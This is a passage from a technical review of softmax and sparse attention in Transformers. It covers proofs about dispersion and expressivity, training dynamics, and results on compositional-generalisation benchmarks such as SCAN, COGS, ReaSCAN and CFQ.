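Kozachinskiy and colleagues define a model's size as the largest of its number of attention heads, the length of its token vectors, and the number of parameters in its output network. They show that no one-layer softmax Transformer can solve the task for all n if its size grows more slowly than every fixed power of n. Their proof holds even if the model's numbers have unlimited precision, unlike an earlier proof by other researchers, which needed to limit that precision.

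The proof splits the input into two parts, the value of g(1) and the list of values for h. In a one-layer model, each head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are each the sum of a term that depends on the first part, a term that depends on the second, and a constant. All the model's information about h therefore passes through a few numbers per head. But h can encode any of the 2ⁿ yes/no patterns over n positions, and a small network that receives so few numbers cannot reproduce them all.

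This obstacle comes from limited depth and size, not from the positivity of the weights. In principle, a second layer removes it, because the first layer can fetch g(x) and the second can use it as a query. Extreme sparsity also has limits. Kozachinskiy and colleagues cite an earlier result by Michael Hahn on "hardmax" attention, in which each head reads only its highest-scoring token. With a fixed number of layers, such models cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

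The same method gives lower bounds for two other tasks. One is to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose sum is a multiple of m. The other is to decide whether two items are linked through a third, as two researchers are when they share a co-author. Kozachinskiy and colleagues suspect that the co-author task stays hard for any fixed number of standard layers, and other researchers have conjectured the same of the three-number task. If so, these tasks would be a more serious limit than function composition, but dense weights would still not be the cause.

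Their remedy, Strassen attention, keeps softmax. Each query scores every pair of tokens rather than single tokens, and softmax gives every pair a positive weight. Fast matrix multiplication reduces the number of operations from n³ to about n^2.37. Strassen attention therefore mixes on a larger scale than standard attention, yet a single Strassen head in a model of constant size can solve the function task.

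The construction multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with n, so that the correct pair's score exceeds all others by a gap that grows as n². The weight on the wrong pairs then shrinks as e^(−n²), up to a constant in the exponent. The answer is a whole number, so rounding removes any error below 0.5. A model whose attention weights are never exactly zero can therefore compose functions without a mistake. This proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. In experiments on simplified versions of the tasks, one-layer models with Strassen attention did learn to reach high accuracy and outperformed standard attention.

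### Training can make softmax too concentrated

Training often pushes softmax to concentrate its weight, rather than spread it widely as the word "indiscriminate" suggests. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a simplified attention head whose value vectors and scores can both change. The loss depends only on the weighted average of the value vectors, so flat weights could achieve the same loss as concentrated ones.

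In this model, each score changes in proportion to its token's weight times the difference between the usefulness of that token's value vector and the weighted average usefulness. Suppose three tokens have equal weights and usefulness 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.2, so the first score rises, the third falls and the second does not move at first. The first token now has more weight, so its value vector learns faster and its lead widens. Varre and colleagues compare this to evolution, where variants of above-average fitness spread at the expense of the rest.

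For a two-way classification loss, they prove that the weights converge to 1 for one token and 0 for the others. Convergence may be slow, because the proof guarantees only that the other weights fall with the logarithm of training time. With a squared-error loss, the process stops early and the weights become only partly concentrated. Functions that treat each score separately, such as the sigmoid, did not show the effect, because they do not compare a token with the average.

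These results make "mixing" a doubtful description of a trained head, but the proof has a narrow scope. It treats the attention scores as free parameters, whereas a real model computes them from the tokens with shared matrices. It also uses one fixed target and does not vary the inputs, so it cannot show whether the learned weights would suit a new combination. The attention weights reach zero only in the limit, so Sargsyan's theorem about exact independence is unaffected.

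Varre and colleagues found a similar tendency in real models. They compared two 7-billion-parameter language models matched in training, one using softmax attention and the other sigmoid attention. The softmax heads placed a much larger share of their weight on their top token.

Attention weights can concentrate on the wrong token. In the proof, they concentrate on whichever token's value vector happened to be the most useful at the start. In trained models, the first token of the text often gets the most weight, whatever its content, a pattern known as an attention sink. Varre and colleagues also trained classifiers on sequences in which every token revealed the correct label. A model with one layer and one softmax head relied on so few tokens that changing a single one could often reverse its answer. This weakness gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers, because different heads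 settled on different tokens.

Naim and colleagues blame softmax for this kind of concentration. They trained 12-layer Transformers with 22.5 million parameters on lists of 11 to 40 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. One task was to decide whether every number in a list was positive. The models worked on much longer lists of similar numbers but failed when a list contained an unusually large one. With a 70 in the list, an attention layer put nearly all its weight on the 70, and the model wrongly classified the whole list as positive. Models made only of attention layers failed in the same way, so the feed-forward networks did not cause the failure.

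In this case softmax discriminates too strongly, and on the wrong basis, because a large number produces a large score whether or not it matters more than the others. Naim and colleagues call this saturation. Both complaints can be true of softmax because it spreads weight across tokens when their scores are close together and puts nearly all the weight on one token when they are far apart.

The two problems call for different remedies, though, and sparse functions did not solve this one. In the second task, the models had to infer a linear function from examples, and the test functions had larger coefficients than those in training. The mean squared errors grew as follows:

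| Spread of the test coefficients (training = 1) | Softmax | Sparsemax | α-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00008 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 45.35 | 78.16 | 81.74 |

Sparsemax and α-entmax also saturate. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number makes them put all the weight on a single token, whereas softmax only approaches this. Raising the softmax temperature gave no consistent improvement either.

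Naim and colleagues instead replace the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. A positive score s becomes (1 + bs)ⁿ and a negative one becomes (1 + b|s|)⁻ⁿ, where b and n are learned. The method then divides each result by the sum of the results. With b = 1 and n = 2, the scores 10 and 5 give weights of 0.77 and 0.23, where softmax gives 0.993 and 0.007. Every token keeps a positive weight, so the attention is denser, and it reduced the errors on both tasks.

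It also lowered perplexity from 21.86 to 19.73 in a language model with 114 million parameters. The accompanying benchmark scores are harder to trust, since the softmax model got 37.8% on a set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing. None of these tests used new combinations of familiar parts, so they do not refute Chen and colleagues on compositional generalisation. They do show that giving every token more weight can improve out-of-distribution results.

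### Selecting by content can speed up learning

The comparison by Ram and colleagues is the best support for the argument against dense weights, although it concerns the speed of learning. Fixed patterns gave no consistent gain even when they kept as many tokens as top-k attention, so it mattered which tokens were dropped. The advantage of top-k held across different activation functions, numbers of layers and optimisers. On ListOps, a task of evaluating nested operations on lists of digits, dense attention learned more slowly as the number of heads rose from one to eight, while the speed of top-k attention barely changed.

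Ram and colleagues offer an explanation based on how sharply a model's error can change when its parameters change slightly, rather than on irrelevant information. Known guarantees for the speed of training and for accuracy on new data of the same kind are better when the limit on this change is smaller. In a Transformer, the limit depends on how sensitive the softmax step is, and they tie this sensitivity to the range of the scores softmax receives.

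For example, if a query produces the scores 5, 4.8, 4.5, −3 and −6, their range is 11. Keeping only the top three reduces it to 0.5, but a fixed window that includes the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens leaves it at 11. Ram and colleagues measured the ranges in their models and found that top-k reduced them.

These are worst-case guarantees, so a better one makes faster learning plausible but doesn't prove that it caused the difference. The gains in accuracy were also modest. On ListOps, the best accuracy on unseen examples was 36.3% for top-k and 35.1% for dense attention, and by the end of training these had fallen to 31.3% and 28.9%. On four of the eight tasks, every form of attention did about as well as guessing on unseen examples, even though the dense models had fitted their training data perfectly. This suggests that exact zeros alone don't lead a model to the underlying rule.

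## Proofs about softmax and sparse attention as inputs grow

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so every new token takes some weight from the tokens already in the input. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard conditions no single token can keep a substantial weight once the input is long enough, even in a head that focuses perfectly on short inputs. They call this effect dispersion.

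Dispersion does the most harm to what they call sharp functions. A function that accepts any number of inputs is sharp if its output can be expressed using only a fixed number of them. The maximum of a list is sharp because it always equals one item, although finding that item requires checking them all. The average is not sharp, since each of the n items has a weight of 1/n. A head that computes a sharp function has to compare every token and then put nearly all its weight on a few.

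### Why each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n

Suppose every score lies between m and M, whatever the number of tokens n. The spread, δ, is M − m. A token's softmax weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all n exponentials.

- The numerator is at most exp(M), and the denominator is at least n × exp(m), so the weight is at most exp(M − m) / n.
- The numerator is at least exp(m), and the denominator is at most n × exp(M), so the weight is at least exp(m − M) / n.

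Together these give

e^(−δ) / n ≤ weight of any token ≤ e^δ / n

Since δ does not depend on n, both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, and so do all the weights between them. For example, with a spread of 2, e^δ is 7.39, so no token in an input of 1,000 tokens can have a weight above 0.0074. A temperature T replaces δ with δ/T, so lowering T postpones dispersion, but no fixed temperature above zero prevents it.

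Softmax weights need not become equal as the input grows, because the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on their scores. A token that scores 4 higher than another gets about 55 times as much weight at any input length. However, the share of the weight held by a fixed number of tokens shrinks. If one token in ten is relevant and scores 4 higher than the rest, the relevant tokens together hold about 86% of the weight at both 100 and 10,000 tokens. Softmax therefore works on long inputs when the number of relevant tokens grows in proportion to the length.

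### Why a finite vocabulary bounds the scores

A head could avoid dispersion if its scores kept growing with the input. Veličković and colleagues prove that scores cannot keep growing in a Transformer with a finite vocabulary, softmax attention and ordinary feed-forward networks.

A finite vocabulary gives finitely many starting vectors, so they all lie in a bounded region. A feed-forward network is continuous, so it maps that region to another bounded region. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which is no longer than the longest of them. Applying these steps layer by layer shows that queries and keys stay within fixed bounds however many tokens there are. Attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, so they are bounded too, and the 1/n result applies to every head that attends to the whole input.

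Some forms of attention do not meet these conditions. ALiBi subtracts a penalty for each step of distance, so its scores fall without limit as the input grows. If all tokens match the query equally well and the penalty is 0.5 per step, softmax gives the current token about 39% of the weight however long the input grows. But a token 100 steps back then needs a content score 50 points higher to get the same weight as the current token. Multiplying the scores by ln n, as Scalable-Softmax roughly does, also breaks the assumption that scores are bounded. A score gap of δ then gives a weight ratio of n^δ instead of e^δ, so a token that scores more than 1 above every other token keeps nearly all the weight on long inputs. Veličković and colleagues also list hard attention, local attention and attention whose weights need not add up to 1 as ways to avoid the result.

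### What the score spreads in Gemma imply

How soon dispersion sets in depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open language models from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across heads, it averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B, with a range of 2.28 to 14.78, and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with a range of 0.09 to 32.74.

For the average head in Gemma 2B, e^δ is about 296. At 100 tokens the limit e^δ / n is 2.96, which rules out nothing because a weight cannot exceed 1. The exact maximum comes from the case where one token has the top score and all the others have the lowest one, which is the leakage calculation for equal rivals in reverse. It gives these figures at a temperature of 1:

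| Head | Spread | Largest possible weight at 100 tokens | Largest possible weight at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 75% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 77% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 2B, widest | 14.78 | 99.996% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 7B, widest | 32.74 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A head with the average spread in Gemma 2B cannot give any token more than half its weight once the input passes about 297 tokens. The head with the widest spread could do so up to about 2.6 million tokens. Dispersion is therefore already severe for a typical head at ordinary lengths, but a few heads could stay sharp on very long inputs. The average alone is not enough to predict whether a model will fail, because a lookup may need only one or two sharp heads, and many others may not need to single out a token.

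The percentages are also best cases, because in a real head most competing tokens score above the minimum. They are based on one file, and the spread may change with the length and content of the input.

Veličković and colleagues suggest why training keeps the spreads moderate. Once a head is sharp enough for the training inputs, the gradient that would lower the irrelevant scores further is almost zero. Errors in the training labels also discourage very large parameters. Veličković and colleagues prove that the spread is at most twice the product of four numbers: the largest factor by which the query matrix can stretch a vector, the same factor for the key matrix, the length of the query token's vector, and the length of the longest key token's vector. Many Transformers normalise token vectors, so the main way to widen the spread is for the query and key matrices to stretch vectors more,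 which makes overfitting more likely.

They connect dispersion to wrong answers by comparing two lists. The first contains one a and n − 1 copies of a smaller item b, so its maximum is a. The second contains only copies of b. A model with one head receives a weighted average of the items, and the two averages differ only because of the weight on a. When that weight is too small to register at the computer's numerical precision, the model must give both lists the same answer, so at least one answer is wrong.

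With a spread of 5.69 and 32-bit numbers, which are precise to about one part in 8 million, this argument guarantees an error only beyond roughly 2.5 billion tokens. In practice a model may confuse the lists far sooner, because it never learned to react to a tiny weight on a. The proof shows that the model must eventually fail, but experiments are needed to find the length at which failure starts.

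### What α-entmax makes possible

α-entmax can avoid dispersion because it gives a weight of exactly zero to any token below its threshold. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* proves that adding such a token leaves all the other weights unchanged. In the earlier sparsemax example, the scores 1.5, 1 and 0 produced a threshold of 0.75 and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding a thousand tokens with a score of 0 does not alter these weights. Under softmax, the same addition cuts the first token's weight from 0.547 to 0.0044.

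The added tokens must score low enough, though. With α = 1.5, the cut-off for the three scores is about −0.14, so a thousand tokens with a score of 0 receive some weight. The first token's weight falls from 0.671 to 0.581, and all the tokens that score 0 share about 16%. A new token with a high score can receive much more, up to all of the weight.

The paper also compares the gaps that the two functions need between relevant and irrelevant scores. Suppose k tokens share a high score and all the rest share a lower one. α-entmax gives each of the k tokens a weight of 1/k, and the rest exactly zero, if the gap is at least k^(1 − α) / (α − 1). The number of irrelevant tokens does not appear in this formula, whereas the gap that softmax needs keeps growing with the input, as in the leakage calculation. With one relevant token, the gaps are:

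| Tokens in the input | Softmax, 90% of the weight on the relevant token | α-entmax with α = 1.5, all the weight | Sparsemax, all the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 2 | 1 |

The attention weights of a sparse head that keeps s tokens have an entropy of at most ln s. For 8 tokens the limit is 2.08, even in an input of 10,000 tokens, where the maximum possible entropy is 9.21. Under softmax, the 1/n result implies an entropy of at least ln n − δ. With a spread δ of 5.69 and 10,000 tokens, this minimum equals the entropy of about 34 equally weighted tokens, and that number grows in proportion to the input length. The paper proves that softmax entropy divided by ln n approaches 1 for any bounded scores.

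The corresponding statement about α-entmax, that this ratio stays below 1 for some bounded scores, is much weaker. If all the scores are equal, α-entmax gives every token 1/n, just as softmax does. Even with varied scores, the number of tokens kept can grow with n. If n scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, sparsemax keeps about √(2n) of them, which is 14 at 100 tokens and 141 at 10,000. Over that range its largest weight falls about tenfold, from 0.14 to 0.014, while softmax's falls a hundredfold.

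In a model with several layers, each early token influences the final output along paths that pass through one token per layer. Softmax leaves every path open, so with n tokens and L layers the number of paths grows as n^L. If each query keeps at most s tokens, the number grows as s^L. With four layers, 1,000 tokens and 10 tokens kept, that is about ten thousand paths instead of a trillion. Each open path can then carry a larger share of the gradient. In the paper's experiments on an 8-layer network with 256 tokens, gradients were up to six times as large as under softmax.

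The proof counts paths but doesn't show that the useful ones stay open. As described earlier, a token that no query keeps gets no gradient through attention. The proof also assumes that the attention weights are independent of the value vectors, which isn't true in a real model.

Federico Barbero and colleagues showed that, under softmax, a long input ending in one copy of a token and the same input ending in two copies produce nearly identical final vectors. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* constructs a case where α-entmax keeps them distinct. The repeated token has a score of 0.5 and a value of 0.707, and every other token has a score and value of 0. With one copy, sparsemax gives it about half the weight, for an output of 0.354. With two copies, they share all the weight, for an output of 0.707. The difference remains however long the input is.

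This construction depends on a gap between 0.5 and 1. If the gap is 1 or more, the single copy also takes all the weight, and both inputs give exactly 0.707. Sparse attention then cannot distinguish the two inputs at any length, because averaging identical values gives the same result for one copy as for two. So the proofs either show that suitable scores exist or assume that a head keeps few tokens. They give no reason to expect that training will find such scores, or that the tokens a head keeps will be relevant.

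### When the answer depends on a few tokens

Sparsity can also be a property of the task. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs where the answer depends on only k tokens and the rest are drawn independently at random. For example, a model might have to find an earlier occurrence of the last three words and return the word that followed it. The answer then depends on seven tokens, however long the text is.

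They analyse an idealised form of attention that scores every set of k tokens instead of single tokens and applies softmax to those scores. With k = 1, it is an ordinary attention head. They prove that a model trained on short inputs also works on longer ones under these conditions:

- The number of relevant tokens, k, is the same at all lengths.
- The relevant tokens lie within a fixed distance of each other, and the model ignores sets that spread further.
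- Scores depend on relative positions, so moving a whole set along the input does not change its score.
- The positions of the relevant tokens follow similar distributions in short and long inputs.
- Some setting of the model has a very small error, ε, at every length.

The longest training input must also be at least four times the fixed distance. Golowich and colleagues show that length generalisation can fail if any one of the main conditions is missing.

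The bound on the test error is ε multiplied by a factor that grows quickly with length. The factor is 10¹³ if training inputs have up to 100 tokens, test inputs have 1,000, and the relevant tokens are equally likely to appear anywhere. The theorem is therefore informative only when ε is zero or extremely close to it.

Dispersion makes such a small error hard to achieve with softmax. The number of candidate sets grows with the input, so if scores were bounded, the correct set's weight would shrink toward zero. Golowich and colleagues allow scores of minus infinity, which make a set's weight exactly zero, and they note that in typical cases the accurate setting must give every wrong set this score. Their theorem therefore depends on exact zeros, even though its formula is a softmax.

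The condition on distance excludes many tasks, including the repeated-words example, where the earlier occurrence may be anywhere. Position coupling can remove this condition by giving related tokens the same position number. For string reversal, the designer numbers the original letters 1 to n and the reversed ones n to 1, so that each letter and its copy count as neighbours. The designer has to know which tokens belong together, which is easy in string reversal and much harder in ordinary text.

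Golowich and colleagues also trained standard softmax Transformers to find marked positions in a sequence and decide whether the bits there contained an odd number of ones. Training inputs had 20 to 50 tokens. Models trained on up to eight marked positions worked almost perfectly on inputs of up to 500 tokens, but their accuracy fell quickly when there were more marked positions than in training, even at familiar lengths. Softmax therefore handled a tenfold increase in irrelevant tokens on this task, though training had exposed the models to widely spaced position numbers.

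For natural language, they trained a model on passages of 64 tokens and extended it to 128. Keeping only five of the oldest 64 tokens preserved nearly all the benefit of the longer passage. They chose the five by checking which removals most reduced the probability of the correct next word. This selection requires knowing the correct word, so the test shows that a few tokens are enough but not that a model can find them without that knowledge.

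### Weighing lost information against overfitting

Discarding tokens may lose information that a model needs, but it may also make overfitting less likely. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, try to measure both effects. They start from softmax weights, keep M tokens and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. If the discarded tokens had a total weight of a, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) between the old weights and the new ones is

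ln 2 + ((1 − a) / 2) × ln(1 − a) − ((2 − a) / 2) × ln(2 − a)

The divergence is 0 when the discarded weight a is 0 and rises to ln 2, about 0.693, as a approaches 1. When top-k attention dropped the third token in the earlier example, it discarded a weight of 0.122, which gives a divergence of 0.044. Only the total discarded weight matters, so losing an irrelevant token gives the same divergence as losing a crucial one with the same weight. The case for sparse attention, however, rests on the assumption that some of the weight is worth discarding.

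Fan and Tan prove that if the scores are independent draws from one distribution without extreme values, keeping a fixed number of tokens discards a growing share of the softmax weight as the input grows, by the same logic as dispersion. Real attention is more concentrated than this assumption allows. In GPT-2, with 1,024 tokens of text, keeping the 32 highest-scoring tokens discarded only 20% of the weight, compared with 63% for a fixed window and 97% for a random selection of the same size. The bound on the loss was off by a factor of ten to a thousand, so independent scores are a poor model of a trained head.

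On the benefit side, Fan and Tan bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same distribution. For an input of n tokens, M of them kept, N training examples and weights rounded to a precision of p, the gap is at most

√( (M / 2N) × (ln(en / M) + ln(1 + 2/p)) )

where errors run from 0 to 1. With 1,024 tokens, 100,000 examples and a precision of 0.01, the limit is 0.04 for 32 kept tokens and 0.18 when all of them stay. These are upper limits, so the larger one doesn't prove that dense attention overfits more.

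The bound also applies only when the choice of tokens does not depend on the input, as in fixed-pattern sparse attention, and the weights are the same for every input. It does not cover top-k attention or α-entmax. Fan and Tan recommend keeping a number of tokens that grows with √n, such as 32 of 1,024 tokens or 100 of 10,000. Their bounds do not favour √n over similar rates, since n^0.4 or n^0.6 would also slow the loss while keeping the limit on overfitting low.

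### New combinations of the same length

Dispersion cannot explain a failure on "red key", because a new pairing adds no tokens. The limit e^δ / n also stays the same, because the bound on the scores already covers every sequence the vocabulary allows.

The result about unchanged α-entmax weights is more relevant to compositional generalisation. By the same reasoning, replacing one zero-weight token with another leaves the output unchanged, so a head could ignore a new, irrelevant word. In "red key", however, both words are relevant, and giving some tokens exactly zero weight does not correct wrong scores.

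Golowich and colleagues' theorem about sparse dependence assumes that the relevant tokens come from the same distribution at every length. Any combination in the test was therefore just as likely in training, so the theorem does not cover new combinations. Fan and Tan's bound also assumes that training and test examples come from one distribution, and a test on "red key" breaks this assumption by design.

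## How standard Transformers perform on new combinations

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found that networks that made almost no mistakes on ordinary test data scored near zero on some tests of new combinations. The case against softmax depends on failures like these, but later work removed many of them while keeping softmax, so dense attention weights alone did not cause those failures. No study in this section shows whether dense attention was a contributing cause, because none replaced softmax with a sparse function while holding everything else fixed.

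### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, generated the SCAN commands from a small grammar with 13 input words and 6 output actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" translates to LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, which means turning left twice to face the other way, jumping, then walking three times. In their best-known test, "jump" appears in training only on its own, while other verbs appear in the full range of commands, such as "run twice". The model then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice".

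"Generalization without Systematicity" tested only recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The highest score on its "jump" test was 1.2%. The network that did best across all the experiments had no attention and scored 0.08% on this test, so a model can fail it without using attention.

The top score was much higher, at 90.3%, when the same test used "turn left" in place of "jump". The training data contain the left-turn action in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left" (LTURN WALK), but the jump action only in the answer to the single word "jump". In a typical network from this experiment, the vectors for "run" and "look" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction. The command with the vector closest to that of "jump" was "run", with a similarity of 0.15. The network had evidently not learned that "jump" is a verb like the others.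 Accuracy rose to 38.3% when Lake and Baroni added eight longer "jump" commands to the training data, and to 88.4% when they added 32.

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, collected scores for Transformers. They also compared T5, a softmax Transformer that Google had pretrained to fill in missing words in general text, with the same architecture trained only on SCAN. One of their tests uses "maximum compound divergence" (MCD), which keeps individual grammar rules about equally common in the training and test data but makes the combinations of rules as different as possible.

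| SCAN test | Original Transformer | T5-small, SCAN only | T5-small, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" seen only alone | 1.0% | 1.4% | 84.1% |
| "Turn left" seen only alone | 99.6% | 45.7% | 73.0% |
| Longer action sequences | 0.0% | 19.4% | 10.9% |
| MCD (average of the splits) | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

The last two columns are a fair comparison because they differ only in pre-training. Pre-training raised the "jump" score from 1.4% to 84.1%, and a larger version of T5 reached 99.5%. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pre-training gives similar words similar vectors, which fits what Lake and Baroni saw in their networks. The "jump" failure therefore seems to come mostly from the model having learned little about that word. Pre-training helped much less on the MCD test, which combines familiar rules in unfamiliar ways. Even the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 scored only 9.1% on it.

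*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Each action in a SCAN answer depends little on the other actions, which favours simple networks.

### COGS: familiar words, familiar and unfamiliar structures

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English, which the model has to translate into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event of smiling whose agent is x₁. The training set has systematic gaps. For example, the noun "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes sentences where it is an object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog".

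The test covers 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 sentences for each. In 18 of them, the sentence structure is familiar and only a word is new to its position. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three need a new structure. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but are subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two have deeper nesting than any training sentence.

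The Transformer made almost no errors on ordinary test sentences but scored 35% on the generalisation set, with scores at or near zero on the three new structures. Making the model five times larger did not help. Training it on 100 examples of each critical word instead of one helped, but only where the structure was familiar. Length explains part of the failure on deeper nesting, since in 90.3% of those errors the models ended their answer too early. A recurrent network with attention scored 32%, so the failure was not unique to Transformers, although both models gave some weight to every input word.

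Scores also depend on notation, so a model that attends to the right words can still lose marks for how it writes the answer. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affect scores, and concludes that COGS is a doubtful test of whether a model understands meaning.

### Commands about a grid

gSCAN pairs each command with a small grid of coloured objects, so the model has to work out which object the words refer to. *Think before you act* (2020) recounts that the first models tested on it failed most of its tasks. A year later Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, found that a general-purpose Transformer, with attention between the command and the grid, did well on most of them and beat more specialised designs.

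ReaSCAN, a successor, uses harder commands. In one, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid must pull a blue circle "in the same row as the small green square", and the model must output the agent's turns, steps and pulls. In one test the target is a red square, which is never the target in training. The Transformer that Qiu and colleagues had used scored 58.9% on this test and averaged 69.9% over seven such tests.

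Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, raised those scores to 93.1% and 82.2%. They made three changes:

- Each grid cell became its own token, with its row and column attached. The earlier model had passed the grid through a convolutional network, which is poor at relating distant cells.
- The command and the grid each got attention layers of their own between the layers that connect the two.
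- The vector for a grid cell stored the properties of a box separately from those of an object in its corner.

The third change was to separate the vectors of the box and the object. ReaSCAN had added them together, so no model could tell from the sum which colour belonged to which. Separating them raised the score from 72.7% to 86.0% in the test that combines the relations "same size as" and "inside of". The mixing was indiscriminate, but it took place in the input, before any attention layer, so exact zeros in attention could not have undone it.

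Adding the correct target's location to the command raised the score to 99.9% on every test. The whole difficulty lay in finding the object.

One ReaSCAN test was unfair because nothing in the training data showed how "that is" differs from "and". The test commands chain two conditions, as in a square that is in the same row as a cylinder that is in the same column as a circle, where the second condition describes the cylinder. In training, "and" joined the two conditions, and both described the target. The model scored 27.3% on the test, and on 93% of the commands it answered exactly as if the second "that is" had been "and". When Sikarwar and colleagues added chains of two conditions to the training data and tested on chains of three, the model scored 85.6%.

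### What changed when the scores improved

In 2021 two groups studied which ordinary settings of softmax Transformers affect generalisation. One of the studies, *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), tested models on benchmarks including PCFG, the string-editing benchmark of Hupkes and colleagues, and CFQ, which requires the model to turn questions into database queries.

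| Test | Earlier Transformer | Best softmax Transformer in the study |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, all 21 gaps | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72% | 96% |
| PCFG, longer inputs | 50% | 85% |
| SCAN, trained on outputs of up to 26 actions and tested on longer ones | 0% | 100% |
| CFQ, average of three MCD splits | 19% | 20% |

Much of the gain on COGS came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had followed common practice and stopped training when the error on ordinary held-out data stopped improving. But a COGS model gets nearly everything right on that data early in training, while its accuracy on the new combinations is still rising. Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code, changed nothing else, and got 65% on the new combinations. With early stopping on, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 cut the score to 2.5%. *Compositional generalization in semantic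 parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021) found that training pre-trained models to convergence also always improved their average accuracy on the new combinations in SCAN and COGS.

A second setting is the relative size of word and position vectors. A Transformer adds the two together, so whichever is larger dominates the sum. The original design multiplied the word vectors by the square root of their dimension, whereas Csordás and colleagues divided the position vectors by it and drew the initial word vectors from a different distribution. Their version scored 80% on COGS and 65% on the longer PCFG inputs, against 78% and 47% for the original scheme and 62% and 63% with neither vector scaled. All three schemes scored 100% on ordinary COGS data.

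Third, they replaced absolute positions ("seventh word") with relative ones ("two words back"). Models with absolute positions tended to learn where training outputs ended and to stop there even when the correct output was longer. Finally, some of their models used the same weights in every layer, because a normal Transformer may learn one operation in its first layer and another in its second. If the test reverses the order, each layer needs an operation that only the other has learned. This explanation of compositional failure does not depend on how attention spreads its weight.

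The SCAN length results help to separate the ability to handle new combinations from the ability to produce longer outputs. The original split trains on outputs of up to 22 actions, and 80% of its test set consists of combinations missing from the shorter training commands. A Transformer with relative positions and shared layers scored 20% on it. When the limit was raised to 26 actions, which brought more of these combinations into training, the same model scored 100%. Its low score on the original split was therefore due largely to new combinations rather than output length.

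COGS has no separate validation set for new combinations, so Csordás and colleagues had to judge their settings on the test data, which is one reason for caution about these gains. The 81% score is also compatible with total failure on new structures, because a model that solved every gap with a familiar structure and none of the three others would get 18 out of 21, or 85.7%.

Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) studied this harder part in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*. They trained small models on twelve tests and raised the average accuracy from 13.7% to 52.7%. They did this with relative positions, shared layers, a larger model and a "copy decoder", an extra output step that can copy a token straight from the input. On COGS, the copy decoder alone raised a small model's accuracy from 17.7% to 52.0%. All the versions that wrote out the formula still scored zero, or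 close to it, on the three new structures.

Ontañón and colleagues then had the model label each word of the sentence with its role, the word it depends on and a few other properties, instead of writing a formula. A fixed procedure assembled the formula from the labels. The model scored 78.4% overall, 29.9% on phrases such as "the cake on the table" in subject position, and 68.1% and 23.3% on the two kinds of deeper nesting. They infer that the encoder can parse the sentence correctly and that the difficulty may lie in writing the output. Since this encoder used softmax throughout, the result is some evidence against the view that dense weights stop a model from representing how its input is put together.

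No version scored above 2% on the "jump" test, and every version that wrote ordinary queries stayed at about 30% on CFQ. Any benefit from exact zeros in the attention weights would be easiest to see on these tests and on the new structures in COGS.

When Ontañón and colleagues rebuilt their models in another software library, they could not reproduce some of the results until both versions used the same default initialisation and placement of normalisation steps. A small advantage for a sparse model over a softmax one may therefore come from such defaults, which most papers never mention, rather than from the attention function.

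### Help with the intermediate steps

On CFQ, the required form of the answer can hide what a model has understood. "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" becomes a query with four clauses, one for each pairing of director and film. The task is much easier if the model may write {M0, M1} directed {M2, M3} and leave the expansion to a program. With this kind of shorthand, the score of Ontañón and colleagues' best model rose from about 30% to 55.5%. Furrer and colleagues used a similar shorthand with the largest T5, which averaged 42.1% across the three MCD splits, against 40.9% without it.

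Supervision during training can help even more. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) trained a Transformer to predict two extra sequences that follow the structure of each SCAN command. The model reached 97.8% accuracy on one of the MCD splits with only 418 training examples, and 100% on longer outputs. However, the extra sequences came from SCAN's grammar, and researchers have no equivalent grammar for English. Pruthi and colleagues' small Transformers also did far better when they learned from intermediate results. Both improvements came from changing the training signal while keeping the same attention function.

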